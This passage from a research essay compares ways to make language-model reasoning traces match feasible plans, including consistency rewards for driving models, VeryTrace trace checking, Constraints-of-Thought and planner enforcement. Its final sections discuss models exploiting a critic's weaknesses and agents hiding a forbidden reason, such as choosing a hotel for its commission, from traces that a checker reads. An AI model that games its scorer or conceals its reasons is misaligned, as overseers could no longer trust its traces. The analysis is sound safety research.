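Pisano and Navigli added these steps to widely used training data for process reward models and report substantial improvements in both mathematical and non-mathematical reasoning. This is evidence that a model can learn to judge reasoning from planning problems, but it does not show whether a planner trained on that model's scores would write more feasible plans.

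A learned scorer adds little for PDDL tasks, since a simulator can give the exact label. PDDL-Instruct already used VAL's feedback in this way. The learned scorer would be more useful for tasks without a simulator. It could inherit gaps in the PDDL files. If the files didn't contain the user's rule, the simulator would label "A can rest on C for now" as correct.

### Rewarding agreement between reasons and paths

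In the driving experiments, a model's path and its stated reason often disagreed. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* describes a training method meant to reduce this disagreement. The driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision (such as "keep lane"), then outputs a path. The method checks whether five pairs agree: images and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path.

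The researchers begin with a constrained objective, which is to minimise D, the average distance from the human driver's path, while keeping the probability that each pair agrees above a set level. But no program can determine whether a justification agrees with a path. They therefore trained a model called Pinocchio to estimate the probability c that a pair agrees, and replaced the constraint with a penalty:

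reward = −D + Σ λ log c,

where the sum runs over the five pairs and λ sets the weight of each. The logarithm is 0 when c is 1 and falls steeply as c approaches 0. A fixed penalty is weaker than a constraint, because the model can accept some disagreement in return for a more accurate path.

They compared this reward with others, always using GRPO and starting from the same supervised model. The training scenes came from the United States. These are the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

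| Training | Average displacement (lower is better) | All five pairs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| GRPO, displacement only | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| GRPO, reasoning compared with an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| GRPO, Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio raised agreement by 18 points compared with rewarding displacement alone, but made the paths about 4% less accurate. The comparison doesn't include collisions or other broken constraints, so it doesn't show that the paths became more feasible.

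Even the gain in agreement depends on one judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both labelled the examples that trained Pinocchio and judged the final results. On a sample of 100 traces, it matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Any systematic error in its judgements would affect both the training and the test.

The researchers expected consistent reasoning to matter most in rare situations, so they used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. With Pinocchio, the reasoning and the path were both appropriate in 7.6% of scenes, which the researchers describe as 1.6 times the rate of Alpamayo-1.5. That is five scenes, versus about three for the comparison models.

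They also acknowledge that a model can write a fully consistent trace and still compute its action some other way. One of their comparison rewards came closer to testing dependence by swapping in reasoning from other examples. It produced 43.9% agreement, about the same as rewarding displacement alone, but that figure doesn't show whether the paths came to depend more on the reasoning.

### When agreement is the only reward

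Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, went further and left the accuracy of the path out of the reward altogether. Their model drives through roadworks, where cones and barriers replace the usual lane markings. It first learned from examples to write a reason, choose one of five labels from "sharp steer left" to "sharp steer right", and draw a path of 15 points. GRPO then used the reward

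F × M.

F is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the label matches the average curvature of the path, 0.5 if only the direction matches, and 0 if neither does. These are the results on 2,032 test examples:

| Training | Label and path agree | Average displacement, in pixels | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, path only | – | 12.10 | 14.66% |
| Supervised, with reason and label | 80.2% | 11.01 | 11.49% |
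| Then GRPO for agreement | 100.0% | 10.68 | 7.03% |

Fewer paths ran into obstacles here, so one measure of feasibility did improve. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with three other sets of annotations, the collision rate fell by 0.9, 1.0 and 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 in the main result. All four versions ended between 7% and 8%, so much of the main result's larger gain came from starting with a higher collision rate. The positions are also measured in image pixels, so the same pixel error can mean centimetres near the car or metres further away.

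This reward's benefit is surprising, because a model that always wrote "go straight" and drew a straight line would get the full reward and drive into the cones. The trained model evidently didn't learn to do this, since its paths also moved closer to those of the human drivers. Its supervised training probably explains why. If most of the labels were already right, changing a path to fit its label would usually improve the path. With worse labels, the same reward could make the driving worse.

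For example, a model that writes "I will put A on C" and then does so acts consistently with its reasoning but breaks the three-block rule.

### Translating a trace so that a program can check it

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) checks the reasoning after the model has written it. A language model first reads the problem without the trace and lists the starting facts, assumptions and constraints. Because the trace is hidden, the model cannot drop a constraint to make a faulty trace look correct. In a second request, a language model translates the trace into small formal steps, each naming its premises and any change to the state.

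A constraint can be an invariant, which must hold in every state, or a goal constraint, which must hold only in the last one. For states s₁, …, s_T, a trace passes if

c(s_t) is true for every invariant c and every t, and c(s_T) is true for every goal constraint c.

The rule about A and C is an invariant. In the formal language it might become `position_A != "C"`, which a program can test at each state of the six-action plan:

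| State | Position of A | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | On B | Holds |
| After "unstack A from B" | In the hand | Holds |
| After "stack A on C" | On C | Broken |
| After "unstack A from C" | In the hand | Holds |
| After "put down A" and all later actions | On the table | Holds |

The checker reports the broken rule and the state where it failed, and the original model revises its answer. Much of the checking, however, still relies on a language model's judgment:

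| Part of the trace | Checker |
|---|---|
| References to earlier steps | Program |
| Calculations and constraints written as formulas | Program |
| Constraints left in English | Language model |
| Assumptions and logical deductions | Language model |
| Whether the conclusion follows | Language model |

In a test where a robot had to cross a grid with obstacles, a program handled only 36% to 43% of the constraint checks, depending on grid size. Language models also did all the translation.

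The plans did improve, as measured by running the final actions in a simulator. The success rate of the thinking version of Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 60.3% to 89.3%. Chain-of-Verification, a prompting method in which the model writes questions to check its own answer, reached 70.0%. Llama-3.3-70B improved from 8.7% to 36.3%, but Qwen, a stronger model, did the translating and judging for it.

Most of this gain remained when Zhong and colleagues replaced the mechanical checks with a language model's judgments. Qwen's success rate fell from 91% to 84% on medium grids and from 82% to 77% on large ones, but rose by one percentage point on small ones. On average, it was still about 26 points higher than the unaided model's. Detailed criticism and up to five rounds of checking seem to have mattered more than the formal language.

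It is also unclear whether this task needed a trace check. The simulator could have run each plan and reported, without any translation, that the robot hit a wall at step nine. Zhong and colleagues compare their method only with prompting methods, so we don't know whether it would beat feedback from the simulator. The benefit may be small, because an error in the trace doesn't make a valid plan infeasible, and the simulator catches invalid plans anyway. A trace check could still help by showing why the model went wrong, for example because its trace had the robot facing the wrong way.

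### Turning constraints into limits on search

A constraint can also restrict which actions a search program may try. Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-of-Thought*, have a language model turn each reasoning step into a pair: an intention in English and a constraint that a program can test. For the three-block rule, the intention might be "keep heavy blocks off C" and the constraint "don't stack A on C". If A(s) is the set of actions possible in state s, the constraint κ reduces it to

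A_κ(s) = {a in A(s) : κ(a) = 1},

where κ(a) is 1 if the action is allowed and 0 otherwise. Once A is in the hand, the legal actions are to put it down, stack it on B, or stack it on C. The constraint removes the last option before the search explores it. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible actions and spends more time on the branches that have looked promising so far.

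The published algorithm enforces the constraints less strictly than this. It uses one constraint per round of search, so "stack A on C" could return in a round guided by a different constraint. If no proposed action passes, the algorithm uses another test and can continue with actions that failed the first. A final check then deletes any action that breaks a constraint, but it doesn't repair the rest of the plan. If it deleted "stack A on C" from the six-action plan, the next action would be "unstack A from C", which is impossible because A is still in the hand. Alrashedy and colleagues acknowledge that this step can leave an incomplete plan.

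The main test uses the board game Risk, where the system places troops according to a strategy that a player has described. The score measures distance from human players' placements rather than feasibility, and lower is better. With GPT-4.1, ordinary tree search scored 0.76 and search with constraints scored 0.51, but chain-of-thought prompting without search scored 0.54. In another test, on scripts that generate 3D objects, the share that ran rose from 94.5% with ordinary search to 95.5% with constraints, or two more scripts out of 200.

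A further experiment suggests that the executable constraints added little when the method also used plain English statements of the player's intentions. In Risk, the score (lower is better) was 0.51 with the full method, 0.52 without the constraints, 0.53 without the intentions and 0.79 without either. Stating what the player wanted was thus about as useful as giving a program constraints to enforce. Applying the constraints during the search worked better than using them to filter the results afterwards. On 100 examples, it improved the score from 0.86 to 0.75 and cut the average time from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds.

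### Leaving the plan to a planner

The strictest form of enforcement is to let a conventional planner write the plan. In La Malfa and colleagues' system, a language model turns the request into a structured summary and then into PDDL files, which a planner uses to find a plan. The model reads the error messages and calls on specialised agents (further prompts to a language model) to repair the syntax, check the timing, or look for constraints missing from the files. The system allows up to four rounds of this before translating the plan back into English.

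The model could encode the rule about A and C by adding a precondition such as `(may-stack ?x ?y)` to the stacking action and listing every pair except A on C as permitted. The planner could then never produce "stack A on C", whatever the model had written in its reasoning.

The benefit depends on the model and the task, and GPT-5.4's large gain on PlanBench was not typical. These are some of the other results in percent:

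| Model and task | Model alone | With agents and planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, PlanBench average | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, PlanBench average | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.4, arranging meetings | 85.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, hard Sokoban | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, hard Sokoban | 34 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard Sokoban | 78 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, hard Sokoban | 76 | 68 |

Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve on PlanBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop from 78% to 20% in Sokoban is more informative. A correct planner produces only plans that are legal under the PDDL files it receives, so the extra failures must have come from incorrect files, searches that found no plan, or the translation back into English. The model seems to have been much better at solving these puzzles than at describing them in PDDL.

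Small differences in success rate on PlanBench and the meeting problems are unreliable because the grading varies. When La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge to grade the same answers three times, the success rate on a task varied by as much as 12 percentage points.

### Faulty scorers and faulty translations

A model trained to satisfy a scorer can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. There is some evidence of this in the driving study. Pinocchio, the critic, was least accurate at judging whether the description fitted the images and whether the justification followed from the description. The model trained with Pinocchio did worse on both than the model whose reasoning was compared with an expert's. The researchers suggest that the trained model picked up the critic's weaknesses.

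Repeated attempts can get a wrong answer past a faulty checker, even without training. In a separate test on school mathematics, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of solutions that contained an error. At that rate, a model that made five independent attempts and was wrong every time would still have an answer accepted about 40% of the time. If VeryTrace rejects all five, it returns the model's next answer unchecked.

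A wrong translation is harder to notice because the checks that follow may all work correctly. Suppose the model turns "A must never be on C" into "C must never be on A". VeryTrace will pass the six-action plan, Constraints-of-Thought will leave "stack A on C" in the search, and a planner will treat that action as legal. VeryTrace will also pass the plan if the model translates the rule correctly but marks it as a goal constraint, because A is on the table by the end.

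Such errors are probably common. In Risk, Alrashedy and colleagues found that 82% of the extracted constraints were correct and that 81% of the constraints that should have been extracted were. Asking a language model to rate the translation may not help much. In VeryTrace, the average rating was 7.72 out of 10 when the checker reached the right verdict and 7.55 when it didn't.

A more practical safeguard is to test the translated rule on a few plans with known answers. The four-action plan should pass and the six-action plan should fail. The six-action plan would pass under both mistranslations above, so this test would catch them.

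### Constraints that no program can test

Checking the trace is more useful when the plan doesn't show whether the agent broke a rule. Suppose a company forbids its travel agent, a language model, from choosing hotels for the commission they pay. The agent could book the same hotel for the commission or because it is close to the station. The itinerary is identical in both cases, so a plan checker can't tell them apart, but checking the trace might reveal the agent's reason.

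A trace can also reveal an assumption about something missing from the files. If the user never mentioned the weight of the blocks, VAL has no weight rule to test, but the model might write "I assume C can carry A". Someone who knows that C can't may then stop the plan before a robot carries it out.

Only a person or a language model can do this kind of checking, and both make mistakes, but an imperfect check can still be worthwhile. Suppose 20% of plans break a rule that no program can test, and a language model checks the traces with the error rates VeryTrace had in mathematics, accepting 9.7% of bad traces and rejecting 11.4% of good ones. Only 2.7% of the accepted plans would then break the rule.

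This calculation assumes that those rates carry over to a different task and that the trace shows the violation. If the agent chose the hotel for its commission but wrote only about the station, the checker could not detect the violation from the trace. Training on the checker's verdict would make such omissions more likely, because a trace that hides the forbidden reason would receive a higher reward than one that states it. A developer can avoid that incentive by keeping the verdict out of the reward and using it to reject plans or refer them to a person.
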